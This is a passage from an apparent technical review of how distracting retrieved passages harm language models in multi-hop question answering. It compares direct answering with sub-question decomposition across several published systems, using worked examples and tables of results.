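Larger models may be less affected by false statements but more affected by random words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the question raised its wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. For a random word, the increase grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The trends were similar in a second model family, but both families are old, and extrapolating to today's much larger models would be speculative.

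Instruction tuning helps too. In Liu and Chu's tests, a true but irrelevant statement lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. *The Intrusion Pathway* tested base models on HotpotQA, so the large losses it found may overstate those in the chat models that most systems use.

In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used internal measurements to decide which parts of a model to train. They looked for neurons, the units inside MLPs, that influenced the answer when a relevant or an irrelevant document was added. Their first search in LLaMA-3-8B found 7,380 neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, and 6,240 neurons were in both sets. Most neurons involved in processing irrelevant text are also involved in processing useful text, so switching them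 all off would probably do harm. After narrowing the sets, the researchers found the neurons for relevant text mainly in the middle layers, and the shared and irrelevant-only neurons mainly in the last few.

Their method, NeuRIT, first trains the irrelevant-only neurons so that the model stops without answering when no document is useful. It then trains all the selected neurons, along with the three layers containing the most shared and irrelevant-only neurons, so that the model summarises the relevant evidence. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 52.3% on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and from 42.3% to 46.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model tested, 2WikiMultihopQA accuracy fell slightly.

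The choice of layers mattered more than the updates to individual neurons. Using randomly chosen neurons to select which layers to train gave only 45.5% on HotpotQA, while leaving the neuron updates out of the second stage gave 53.3%, slightly better than the full method. NeuRIT improved accuracy whether or not the retrieved text contained the answer. Without a test on contexts free of distractors, we can't tell whether it reduced the accuracy lost to distractors.

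### What a final prompt without distractors should change

If the final step is a separate model call that receives only the question and the sub-answers, its prompt contains no distractor passages for any head to attend to. The findings imply that this should eliminate the harm from irrelevant text at this step, whereas masking ten heads removed only about half of it. If the model instead writes its sub-answers and final answer in one reply, below the original passages, its heads can still attend to those passages when it gives the final answer.

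Distractors can still cause errors in the earlier calls, and those errors may become harder to correct. If a sub-answer wrongly gives the arena's capacity as 4,500, entrainment should make that number more likely in the final step, and the passage with the correct figure, 3,677, is no longer in the prompt. Removing irrelevant text should therefore help most when the sub-answers are right.

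## How does sub-question decomposition work, and why might it help?

Sub-question decomposition replaces one hard reading task with several easier ones. The basic procedure is:

1. Split the question into sub-questions that each ask for one fact.
2. Choose passages for each sub-question.
3. Answer each sub-question in its own prompt.
4. Insert earlier sub-answers into the later sub-questions that depend on them.
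5. Answer the original question from the sub-questions and sub-answers.

*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) describes a current system that works this way. The language model writes one sub-question, and a search with that sub-question returns ten passages. A smaller model, which Kang and Li trained to make yes-or-no decisions, keeps up to five passages that it rates as more likely relevant than not. The language model answers the sub-question from these passages, and an ordinary program adds the sub-question and its answer to a table. The smaller model then decides whether the table contains enough to answer the original question. If so, the language model gives the final answer from the table alone; otherwise, it writes another sub-question, up to a limit of six.

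DeFT-RAG splits only some questions into sub-questions. It first searches with the original question, and if the smaller model estimates at least a 70% chance that the results contain all the evidence, the language model answers directly. The language model also answers directly if six steps have not produced enough facts. DeFT-RAG's overall scores therefore reflect both direct answering and decomposition.

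Whether a system can write all the sub-questions at once depends on the question. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) presents a system that sorts questions before writing sub-questions. A comparison, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more teams, already names both people, so the model writes all the sub-questions at once. For other questions, it writes them one at a time, because a later sub-question may need the name of a bridge entity that an earlier one identifies.

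Another option is to use a placeholder, as in *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where "#1" stands for the first sub-answer until a program fills it in. If that answer is a list, the program can run the next sub-question once for each item.

### The arena question in two steps

Bhuiya and colleagues give two human-written sub-questions for the arena question: which arena the Maineiacs played their home games in, and how many people that arena seats. The table shows what should happen with a clean context and what happens if the model follows the false chain.

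| Step | Clean context | False chain followed |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | Where did the Lewiston Maineiacs play their home games? | The same |
| First sub-answer | Androscoggin Bank Colisée | Maple Leaf Arena |
| Second sub-question | How many people can the Androscoggin Bank Colisée seat? | How many people can the Maple Leaf Arena seat? |
| Second sub-answer | 3,677 | 4,500 |
| Final answer | 3,677 | 4,500 |

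With the invented passages in the prompt, the final answer depends almost entirely on the first call. If the model distinguishes the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena from home games, the second sub-question names the Colisée. The passage with the 4,500 spectators is then about a building with a different name, so the model can easily exclude it.

If the model misses the difference, 4,500 is the correct answer to the second sub-question, and the two sub-answers used in the final step are consistent with each other.

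The wording of the sub-questions matters even when the context has no distractor passages. If the model shortens the second sub-question to "What is the capacity of the Colisée?", then 4,000, the other number in the gold passage, correctly answers the sub-question but is the wrong final answer.

### Reading comprehension and factored cognition

The method has two origins, which partly explain why current designs differ. In reading comprehension, researchers wanted to reuse models that could answer simple questions but not multi-hop ones. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced DecompRC, a system that cuts a question into pieces and lightly edits them. For example, one HotpotQA question asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a basketball tournament, plays for. DecompRC splits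 it into a question about who the player was and the question "Which team does ANS play for?", then replaces "ANS" with the first answer, Buddy Hield.

For such questions, the last sub-answer is the final answer, so no model has to combine the sub-answers. DecompRC also tries other ways of splitting each question, and a trained scorer picks the result it rates most reliable. DecompRC needed only 400 labelled questions to learn where to split.

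Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, did not use such labels. They collected about ten million simple questions from the web and trained a model to turn multi-hop questions into simple questions like these. They also added a separate model to combine the sub-answers in the final step.

The other origin is factored cognition, a research programme at the non-profit Ought. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. In a May 2018 talk, Ought (2018) described a version with human workers. Each person gets one question and a short time, for example 15 minutes, and can take notes, reply or ask sub-questions, which other people answer in their own workspaces. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, so nobody needs to know the whole problem.

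Ought wanted to make good reasoning explicit enough for machine learning to imitate, not to protect against distractors. The approach is part of iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI systems whose reasoning people would endorse at each step. Ought's design lets workers open large documents. For example, a question about why a character in a book crashed a car can include a pointer to the book. The worker is isolated from the rest of the problem but can still be misled by text in the book.

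By 2022, language models could replace the human workers. Ought's *One-step amplification*, a programming tutorial, has a model write sub-questions and answer each one separately. The program then places the sub-questions and their answers above the original question as "relevant background information". The example asks about the effect of creatine on cognition and supplies no passages, so the sub-answers come from the model's memory. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which applied the approach to questions about scientific papers, reports that splitting tasks improved results mostly by helping the model use long contexts.

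### Designs that share a name

Researchers use "decomposition" for systems that differ in how much distracting text each call receives. Four choices matter most:

| Choice | More exposure to distractors | Less exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One prompt for everything | A separate prompt for each sub-question |
| Passages | All passages for every sub-question | A selection for each sub-question |
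| Final step | Passages and sub-answers | Sub-answers only |
| Sub-answers | Short summaries with evidence | Bare strings |

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of prompting a model to break a question into sub-questions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the sub-questions, sub-answers and reasoning in one reply. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a new context that doesn't include the original question. Bhuiya and colleagues used the one-reply kind of prompt against false chains, which keeps every distractor in the model's context.

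*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) keeps all ten HotpotQA paragraphs available throughout, while DeFT-RAG searches again for each sub-question and filters the results. If a system that filters passages does better, the improvement may come from the filter rather than the sub-questions.

Sub-question decomposition removes distractors from the last prompt only if the final step leaves out the passages, as in DeFT-RAG. The final model of Perez and colleagues still reads all the original passages, along with the question, sub-questions and sub-answers. *Hi-Q* (2026) supplies the sub-answers and every document retrieved along the way. The final step in Khot and colleagues' system depends on the dataset. On CommaQA, whose questions are about invented entities, the system returns the last sub-answer. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, it gives the final model the retrieved paragraphs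 again.

For each sub-answer, *CompactRAG* (2026) extracts only a string, such as a name, and inserts it into the next sub-question. *State-Centric Decision Process* stores the sub-question, the title of the supporting passage, the finding and the bridge entity. A second model checks that the passage supports the finding.

Longer sub-answers can preserve details that a later step needs. Perez and colleagues found that their final model scored 80.1 F1 on HotpotQA when given the whole sentence containing each sub-answer, and 77.8 when given only the sub-answer. The model could also read the passages, so the benefit might be different for a model that couldn't.

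Extra text also brings back distractors. *CIRAG* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between short facts, which contain little noise but little context, and sentences or whole documents, which contain more of both. Its system starts with the short facts and moves to longer text only if the model judges them insufficient. In the arena example, the answer "Maple Leaf Arena" alone doesn't show the mistake, but with a summary such as "They played their playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena", the model could catch it in a later step.

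### What the final step depends on

The difference from direct answering is easier to see in symbols. Let q be the original question, C the set of passages and a the answer. Direct answering samples an answer from

$$p(a \mid q, C).$$

Decomposition first answers each sub-question s_i from its own passages C_i, which may be all of C or a selection:

$$p(a_i \mid s_i, C_i).$$

The final step then uses only the n sub-questions and their answers:

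$$p(a \mid q, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n, a_n).$$

Perez and colleagues use a similar expression for their final model, but theirs keeps C after the bar. Without C, the passages can influence the final answer only through the sub-questions and sub-answers, so a distractor that changes none of these can't affect the final step. But a useful fact that no sub-answer mentions is also lost, unless the model learned it in training.

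### Reasons to expect protection

Sub-questions should make it easier to judge which passages are relevant. The arena question doesn't mention the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, so a model has to connect two passages before it can tell that the one about the Colisée matters. The second sub-question names the Colisée, so the model should be able to recognize that passage as relevant without making the connection first.

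Decomposition should also reduce the number of plausible wrong answers in each call. Suppose the prompt gives the capacities of five arenas. When the model answers the question directly, all five numbers are the right type of answer. With decomposition, the first sub-question asks for an arena, so none of the numbers fits. The second asks about one named arena, so four of the numbers are for the wrong arena. This advantage remains even if every call receives all the passages.

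Finally, the last call doesn't contain the distractors, so attention heads can't draw on them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that separate contexts also help against another kind of misleading input. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 29.1 points if the model split the question within one reply, but by only 9.2 points if it answered the sub-questions in separate contexts. Their tests supplied no passages, so the result is indirect evidence about distractors.

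### Distractors still reach the sub-questions

The calls that answer the sub-questions still have to read the passages, and distractors can cause errors even on simple questions, as hard distractors did on Natural Questions. Each hop adds another opportunity for a distractor to cause an error, so a four-hop question has four.

Kang and Li also found large losses in accuracy when a single search was enough to find the evidence. They selected 92 MuSiQue questions of this kind and gave GPT-4o-mini the top ten passages. It answered 63.0% correctly, and 79.3% when they kept only the gold passages. On 135 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 87.4%. Kang and Li take this as a sign that distractors harm every step of a decomposition. However, these were whole multi-hop questions, and the model may do better on the simpler sub-questions.

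Searching with a sub-question may even bring in harder distractors. A query about the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena will tend to return other passages about the team's games and venues, including the one on the playoffs. MuSiQue includes a similar difficulty because its distractors come from searches with the sub-questions. Once a system has the right bridge entity, the entity's name should help rule out many of these distractors.

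### How accurate must each step be?

Several fairly accurate steps can be worse than one less accurate step. Suppose direct answering is right 62% of the time among distractors, as in the invented paired test. Suppose also that each sub-answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, that all n of them must be right, and that the final step never makes a mistake. Decomposition is then right with probability p^n, and it matches direct answering when

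$$p = 0.62^{1/n}.$$

| | Two hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step needed to reach 62% | 79% | 89% |
| Final accuracy at 85% per step | 72% | 52% |

With 85% accuracy per step, splitting the question gains ten points on two-hop questions and loses ten on four-hop questions.

Several of these assumptions are unrealistic, and some make decomposition look worse than it is. Direct answering usually also becomes less accurate as hops are added. If direct answering were right only 45% of the time on four-hop questions, each decomposition step would need 82% accuracy to match it, not 89%.

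The steps are not independent either, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose the model gets every step right on half the questions and 70% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 85% per step, but final accuracy is 75% for two hops and 62% for four. On the four-hop questions, decomposition would then leave accuracy unchanged instead of lowering it by ten points.

A model can sometimes reach the right answer even if it gets a step wrong. For example, it can miscount Michael Jordan's teams and still correctly say that he played for more than Kobe Bryant. Min and colleagues showed in their study of shortcuts that many HotpotQA questions don't require both hops.

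The perfect final step, by contrast, flatters decomposition. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, analysed a related method that cuts a long text into chunks and combines the results. They write the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

$$\rho = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

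For sub-questions, the first factor falls below 1 if even perfect sub-answers leave out something the final answer needs. The second falls below 1 if the final step combines perfect sub-answers badly, and the third if the sub-answers are wrong. The break-even calculation includes only the third. If the other two factors were 0.95 each, the results at 85% per step would fall from 72% to 65% for two hops and from 52% to 47% for four.

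Higher accuracy with distractors present also doesn't guarantee a smaller distractor drop. In the invented paired test, direct answering fell 18 points, from 80% with a clean context to 62% with distractors. Suppose distractors lower the accuracy of each sub-question call from 95% to 85%. Under the original assumptions, the accuracy of a two-hop decomposition then falls from 90% to 72%, also 18 points. Decomposition is ten points more accurate than direct answering in both conditions, but no more resistant to distractors. For its drop to be smaller, each call would have to start at 95% and lose less than ten points.

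## Does answering from sub-answers hold up better against distractors?

Sub-question decomposition can reduce how much distractors lower a small model's score, if the model is trained to use it. It is still unclear whether leaving the passages out of the final step helps. The closest experiment to a direct test is in *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2023). Adding two distractors lowered a model's F1 by 7.9 points when it answered directly, and by 1.9 points when it had learned to answer sub-questions first. But the model trained on sub-questions still had every passage in its input when it gave the final answer. The main comparisons in the other studies below don't include a context without distractors.

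### Comparing the drops

A fair test needs four runs per question. Each method answers once with a clean context and once with distractors, and the model, the questions and the distractors are the same for both. In this invented example, direct answering has the scores from the earlier paired test:

| Method | Clean context | With distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 80 | 62 | 18 |
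| Decomposition | 74 | 68 | 6 |

Decomposition is six points worse with a clean context, six points better among distractors, and more resistant to them. Its drop is 12 points smaller. The same figure comes from taking its lead among distractors and subtracting its lead with a clean context:

$$(80-62)-(74-68) = (68-62)-(74-80) = 12.$$

A study that tests both methods only with distractors present measures just the difference between their scores (68 − 62), so it can't show which method's score drops less when distractors are added.

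A small drop in score when distractors are added is weak evidence of robustness if the method already scored low without them. A method that scores 10 with a clean context can't lose more than 10 points.

To test the effect of the final step, researchers would also have to compare two versions of decomposition, one whose final prompt contains only the sub-questions and sub-answers and one whose final prompt also includes the passages. Otherwise, a smaller drop in accuracy could come entirely from the earlier steps.

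### Chain-of-Questions

Zhu and colleagues trained LongT5-Base, a small model for long inputs, to write a sub-question, answer it, and then write the next one. At each step the model processes the question and all the passages again, along with the sub-questions and sub-answers so far. The last sub-answer is the final answer.

The sub-questions for 6,233 of the HotpotQA training questions came from a dataset in which people split questions without looking at the passages. A separate model split the rest. Nobody had labelled the sub-answers, so the training procedure searched for sequences of sub-answers that ended in the right final answer and taught the model to produce those.

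The clean test had 5,901 HotpotQA questions with only their two gold paragraphs. For the distractor test, the researchers took 3,627 of these questions and mixed in two paragraphs from the AddDoc attack, which share much of the question's wording. The F1 scores were:

| Model and method | Clean context | Two distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, direct | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 |
| LongT5, direct, with sub-questions in the input | 85.2 | 78.2 | 7.0 |
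| LongT5, sub-questions and sub-answers | 85.1 | 83.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 69.7 | 57.1 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5, sub-questions and sub-answers in one reply | 66.8 | 58.9 | 7.9 |

The direct and decomposed versions of LongT5 score almost the same without distractors. With distractors, the decomposed version leads by 5.7 points, almost entirely because its score drops less. Giving the model the sub-questions without having it answer them made little difference, so the benefit depends on the sub-answers and the training that produces them rather than on better wording alone.

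The clean and distractor scores don't cover exactly the same questions. If the 3,627 questions are easier or harder than the full set, both drops in the LongT5 comparison are inaccurate. The difference between the drops is more reliable, because it changes only if one method does unusually well on that subset with a clean context.

Weaker versions of the decomposed model also lost less than two points when distractors were added. Without LongT5's two extra training tasks, which were to mark the supporting sentences and the position of the answer, the decomposed model scored 78.1 with a clean context and 76.5 with distractors. When it learned only from the 6,233 questions that people had split, it scored 74.7 and 72.8. Both versions were less accurate than direct answering even with distractors, so a user would be better off with the direct model in these cases, although distractors reduce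 its accuracy more.

The best-known result from this work is that its fine-tuned LongT5 beat a prompted GPT-3.5 by 24.3 points on the distractor test. LongT5 was already 18.3 points ahead with a clean context, so only six points of that lead come from GPT-3.5's score falling further when distractors were added. GPT-3.5 was also using sub-questions, since its two worked examples showed questions split into sub-questions with their answers.

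GPT-3.5's two rows look much like the invented example. Decomposition scored 2.9 points lower than the direct prompt with a clean context and 1.8 points higher with distractors. The comparison is rough, because the direct prompt had no worked examples and told the model to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 also often put its answer in the wrong format, and removing two sentences about format from the direct prompt lowered its score by more than ten points. Some of the gap between the two prompts may be due to formatting.

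One of the study's examples shows how a sub-answer can help a model reject a distractor. The question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model first marked as evidence a sentence from an AddDoc paragraph about a different person. Once it had the sub-answer "Shirley Temple", it marked the right sentence, which says she was Chief of Protocol of the United States. Across the two-hop questions in the distractor test, the share of supporting sentences the model identified correctly rose from 75.6% in the first step to 83.2% in the second. This fits the idea that naming the bridge entity makes the relevant passage easier to recognise.

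However, the model didn't always follow the steps. One question asked about an airline that uses Gogo's in-flight internet and opened in 1984. Although 17 airlines use the service, the model answered the first sub-question with the final answer, "Virgin Atlantic", and then repeated it for the second. A correct final answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model used the decomposition to reach it.

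AddDoc paragraphs did not lower the scores of Llama-2 models that lost accuracy to false chains. Resistance to two AddDoc paragraphs is therefore weak evidence that decomposition would protect a current model from a false chain.

### Swapping one set of distractors for another

The two older studies that people often cite as evidence of robustness did not include a test without distractors. They compared the usual HotpotQA distractors with a different set, so they measured only how much further scores fell with the new set. A method that scores 90 without distractors and 60 with either set would show no loss in this comparison, even though distractors lower its score by 30 points.

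Min and colleagues tested DecompRC in this way in 2019. They chose eight new distractors per question with the same word-matching search, excluding the old ones. Perez and colleagues used the same set in 2020 to test their system, ONUS. The table gives F1, with losses calculated before rounding. "Simple" means the model that reads the passages was trained only on single-hop questions.

| Reading model | Method | Usual distractors | New distractors | Loss |
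|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Direct | 67.1 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| BERT | DecompRC | 70.6 | 59.1 | 11.5 |
| BERT, simple | Direct | 56.3 | 49.6 | 6.6 |
| BERT, simple | DecompRC without its scorer | 61.7 | 58.3 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa | Direct | 77.0 | 67.1 | 9.9 |
| RoBERTa | ONUS | 80.1 | 77.1 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa, simple | Direct | 66.7 | 66.5 | 0.2 |

BERT lost 22.4 points to distractors when it answered directly and 11.5 with decomposition, but the two versions were also trained differently. Direct BERT learned from all of HotpotQA. DecompRC's reader learned only from single-hop questions, and only the scorer that picks the final answer learned from multi-hop ones. The two "simple" versions make a fairer comparison. The direct one lost 6.6 points and the decomposed one 3.4, a gap of 3.2 points instead of 10.9.

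The direct models seem to have learned a shortcut from the usual distractors when trained on multi-hop questions, and losing it probably explains much of the drop in scores when the distractors are swapped. The new distractors rank lower in the same search, so they shouldn't be harder, but BERT did worse on them after training on all of HotpotQA (44.7) than after training on simple questions (49.6). RoBERTa's gain from multi-hop training shrank from 10.3 points with the usual distractors to 0.6 with the new ones. In their study of HotpotQA shortcuts, Min and colleagues found a similar drop when only about 10% of the distractors came from the original set, and retraining recovered about two thirds of it.

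Perez and colleagues also tested the models with AddDoc-style distractors. Direct RoBERTa fell 11.8 points, from 77.0 to 65.2, while ONUS fell 3.9 points, from 80.1 to 76.2. This difference is large compared with the error margins, which are only a few tenths of a point across five training runs.

A system can get such a result without decomposition. HGN, which uses a graph of the passages and doesn't split the question, lost about 3.3 points on the AddDoc-style test and 6.1 on the new distractors. It was trained on labels of the sentences that support each answer, but so was SAE, which lost 19.1 and 17.6 points. The labels alone therefore don't explain HGN's resistance.

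In ONUS, the sub-answers mattered more than the sub-questions. On the usual distractors, the final model scored 80.1 with both, 80.2 with only the sentences that contain the sub-answers, and 76.9 with only the sub-questions, about the same as the direct baseline's 77.0. Even with sub-questions drawn at random from a large collection and edited to mention the right names, the model lost only 7.5 points on AddDoc-style distractors, compared with 11.8 for direct answering.

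These results may also fail to carry over to current systems because both teams' readers process each paragraph separately and then choose the best answer. The direct version therefore cannot connect two paragraphs, whereas a sub-answer lets the model use a fact from one paragraph when it reads the next. A current language model can already connect passages in its prompt, so it may gain less from sub-answers. The Chain-of-Questions experiment is the better guide to current systems because LongT5, the model it used, also processed the paragraphs together.

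The final steps in DecompRC and ONUS both use passage text, not only sub-answers. DecompRC's scorer takes as input the question, a candidate answer and the paragraph that answer came from. ONUS gives its final model all ten paragraphs.

### Prompted models

Khot and colleagues' Decomposed Prompting comes closer to answering from sub-answers in its test on CommaQA-E, where the last sub-answer is returned as the final answer. The passages include many distractors, and the model can't answer from memory because the entities are invented. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, decomposition was more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes its reasoning in one reply.

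Khot and colleagues did not run the same comparison without distractors, and they offered another explanation for the gain, which is that separate prompts leave room for more worked examples of each kind of sub-question. Giving each kind its own prompt raised accuracy slightly further. They also shortened the dataset to fit the model's limit of 2,049 tokens.

Their tests on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue retrieved paragraphs by search and kept them in the final step. On 300 questions from each dataset, decomposition beat a single search with the whole question, except with OpenAI's Codex model on HotpotQA, where the two were about equal. Decomposition also searched several times per question, so it had more chances to find the gold passages.

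Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by the user, but gave no passages. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, taking only the yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. In the table, the accuracy with a suggestion is the accuracy without one minus the reported drop.

| Method | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
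| Direct answer after worked examples | 79.7 | 63.1 | 16.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 64.7 | 21.3 |
| Decomposition in one reply | 85.6 | 56.5 | 29.1 |
| Decomposition in separate prompts | 81.8 | 72.6 | 9.2 |

Separate prompts scored 4.2 points lower than chain of thought without a misleading suggestion and 7.9 points higher with one. This is the clearest real case of a method that helps only when misleading text is present.

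However, separate prompts should protect less against distractors than against a user's bad suggestion. In the experiment, the suggestion never reached the prompts for the sub-questions, but distractor passages do, because the model needs passages to answer the sub-questions. The experiment also used an early version of Claude from 2023.

### A final step with only sub-answers

ChainRAG is the only system here that researchers tested both with and without passages in the final step. In *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model split the question into sub-questions, then search for sentences and answer each sub-question in turn. Because a sub-question such as "Where was this author born?" makes a poor search query, the system rewrites it with the name from the earlier sub-answer.

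They then tried two ways of producing the final answer. In one, the model received only the sub-questions and sub-answers. In the other, it received only the sentences that the searches had found, with duplicates removed and the most relevant ones first. The sub-questions and searches were the same in both. Each dataset had 200 questions, and the F1 scores were:

| Model | Dataset | Sub-answers only | Sentences only | Difference |
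|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MuSiQue | 47.8 | 49.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.2 | 65.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 60.6 | 64.5 | −4.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | MuSiQue | 51.7 | 49.4 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4 | 70.6 | −3.2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | HotpotQA | 55.4 | 64.2 | −8.8 |

Answering from sentences did better in five of the six comparisons. GPT-4o-mini did better overall from sub-answers. On MuSiQue, it scored 50.5 F1 from sub-answers and 47.9 from sentences, although its exact match was slightly lower from sub-answers (37.0% against 38.5%). With 200 questions per dataset, a difference of 1.5 points in exact match is three questions, so most of these gaps are too small to rely on. The exception is GLM-4-Plus on HotpotQA, where the gap in exact match is 16 questions.

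Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini reasons better from short facts, while the other two models handle long text better. They also point out that the model can use the sentences to recover from a wrong or missing sub-answer.

These results count against a large general benefit from removing the passages from the final prompt. If irrelevant text there were the main problem, the version without passages should have scored higher more often. But the sentences had already been searched, ranked and limited to 3,000 words, so they probably contained fewer distractors than a full set of passages. Zhu and colleagues also didn't run either version with only the gold sentences, so their results don't show how much accuracy each version lost to distractors. The version with only sub-answers could have lost less and still be less accurate both with and without distractors.

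### Search systems from 2026

Newer systems are more accurate, but most of their gains come from better search, which makes the gains harder to interpret. *Hi-Q* first tries to answer the whole question from five retrieved passages. If the model finds no answer, the system splits the question in two, answers the first part, and uses that answer in the second. It can split each part again. The final step receives the sub-answers and the retrieved passages.

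With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the average exact match over 1,000 questions from each of the three datasets was:

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| One search, no decomposition | 48.2 |
| Sub-questions that ignore which answers they depend on | 47.1 |
| All sub-questions written at the start | 51.5 |
| Full system | 57.9 |

The gain from decomposition depended on when and how the system split the question. Writing all the sub-questions at once gained 3.3 points over a single search, while splitting without accounting for dependencies between sub-questions lost 1.1. In a smaller test of 300 questions, the full system scored 60.7% and a version that always split the question scored 57.3%, a difference of about ten questions.

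*Hi-Q* also gives direct evidence that better search causes much of this gain. For 279 of the MuSiQue questions that the system split, searching with the whole question found all the gold passages only 7.9% of the time. Searching with the sub-questions found them all 42.7% of the time, with the same limit of five passages. A model given more of the right passages will score higher even if it is no better at ignoring the wrong ones.

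One comparison in the paper comes closer to testing the effect of distractors. The researchers ran the systems on the same questions with two collections, a small one of 6,000 to 12,000 passages and a full one of 139,000 to 5.2 million. Nearly all the extra passages are irrelevant to any given question. The table shows how many F1 points each system lost when it searched the full collection instead of the small one.

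| System | Splits the question? | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hi-Q* | Yes, when needed | 7.5 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Least-to-Most | Yes | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Self-Ask | Yes | 24.8 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step | No | 8.4 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| PropRAG, which searches a graph of facts | No | – | 13.6 | 10.9 |

Both the smallest and the largest losses came from systems that split questions. Self-Ask lost about three times as much as IRCoT on HotpotQA, so splitting questions does not by itself protect a system when the collection grows.

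A larger collection also makes the gold passages harder to find, so these losses are not distractor drops. On MuSiQue, the share of gold passages that appeared in the top five results fell from 75.8% to 57.9% for PropRAG, but only from 75.7% to 70.8% for *Hi-Q*. Missing passages could explain much of the gap between the two. The paper also has no full-collection result for a single search with direct answering, which would be the most useful baseline.

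*PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the passages out at the end and uses the last sub-answer as the final answer. One model writes the sub-questions, another answers them from retrieved passages, and a third checks the passages and the answers. With 4-billion-parameter models searching 21 million Wikipedia passages, the system reached an exact match of 30.6% on MuSiQue, 50.2% on HotpotQA and 57.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue it beat the strongest earlier trained system by 11.2 points and GPT-5 by 7.2.

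Those margins combine the effects of decomposition, special training for each model, a three-stage search and the checking step. The strongest earlier system also used a different 3-billion-parameter model, and its scores come from its own paper. In one analysis, the checking step corrected 13 wrong answers and made two right ones wrong, so it accounts for some of the gain.

Liu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered HotpotQA questions directly from the results of a single search, it got 19.2% exact match, half the 38.4% it got from memory. Distractors are a likely cause, since the search only added text. But the study didn't test Gemini with the gold passages alone, and a prompt that restricts the model to the retrieved passages would also lower its score when the search misses the gold ones.

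### Results by study

The table shows what the final step received in each study and the scope of the results. A "clean run" is a run from the comparisons above with gold passages and no distractors.

| Study | Final step received | Clean run | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Chain-of-Questions | All passages and earlier sub-answers | Yes, on a larger set of questions | A drop of 1.9 points instead of 7.9 in a small trained model | Any effect of removing the passages |
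| Min and colleagues, DecompRC | A candidate answer and its paragraph | No | A smaller loss when the distractors change, partly due to training | The distractor drop |
| Perez and colleagues, ONUS | All passages and sub-answer sentences | No | A smaller loss on two altered sets | The drop, or the effect on models that can connect passages |
| Khot and colleagues, Decomposed Prompting | On CommaQA-E, nothing beyond the last sub-answer; with search, the retrieved passages | No | Higher accuracy than chain of thought among distractors | Whether the distractors did less harm |
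| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Sub-answers and the original question | No passages at all | Separate prompts reduce the harm from a wrong suggestion | Anything direct about distractor passages |
| Zhu and colleagues, ChainRAG | Sub-answers only, or sentences only | No | Sub-answers alone are often no better than sentences | Which version has the smaller drop |
| *Hi-Q* | Sub-answers and retrieved passages | No | Well-timed splitting improves search and accuracy | Resistance apart from better search |
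| Liu and colleagues, PRISMA | Nothing beyond the last sub-answer | No | A system that ends with a sub-answer can be highly accurate | How much decomposition contributes |

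## When does decomposition fail or add errors?

Decomposition can let one wrong sub-answer cause further errors. In the arena example, a model that mistakes the Maple Leaf Arena for the team's home will next look for that arena's capacity. If the system searches again, the new query favours the passage that mentions 4,500 spectators and may not return the one on the Colisée. A final step without the passages then cannot detect the mistake.

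*THOR* (2026), which presents a multi-hop system, describes a chain built on a wrong sub-answer as locally coherent but globally wrong. *GRASP* (2026) reports this weakness in its own design, which gives each sub-question to a separate agent. An agent can repeat its search but can't revise an answer once it has committed to it. If that answer is wrong, later agents use up their whole token budget on a chain that can no longer be correct. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system looked for the wrong television network, NBC instead of CBS, repeated the same search four times, and then made up an answer.

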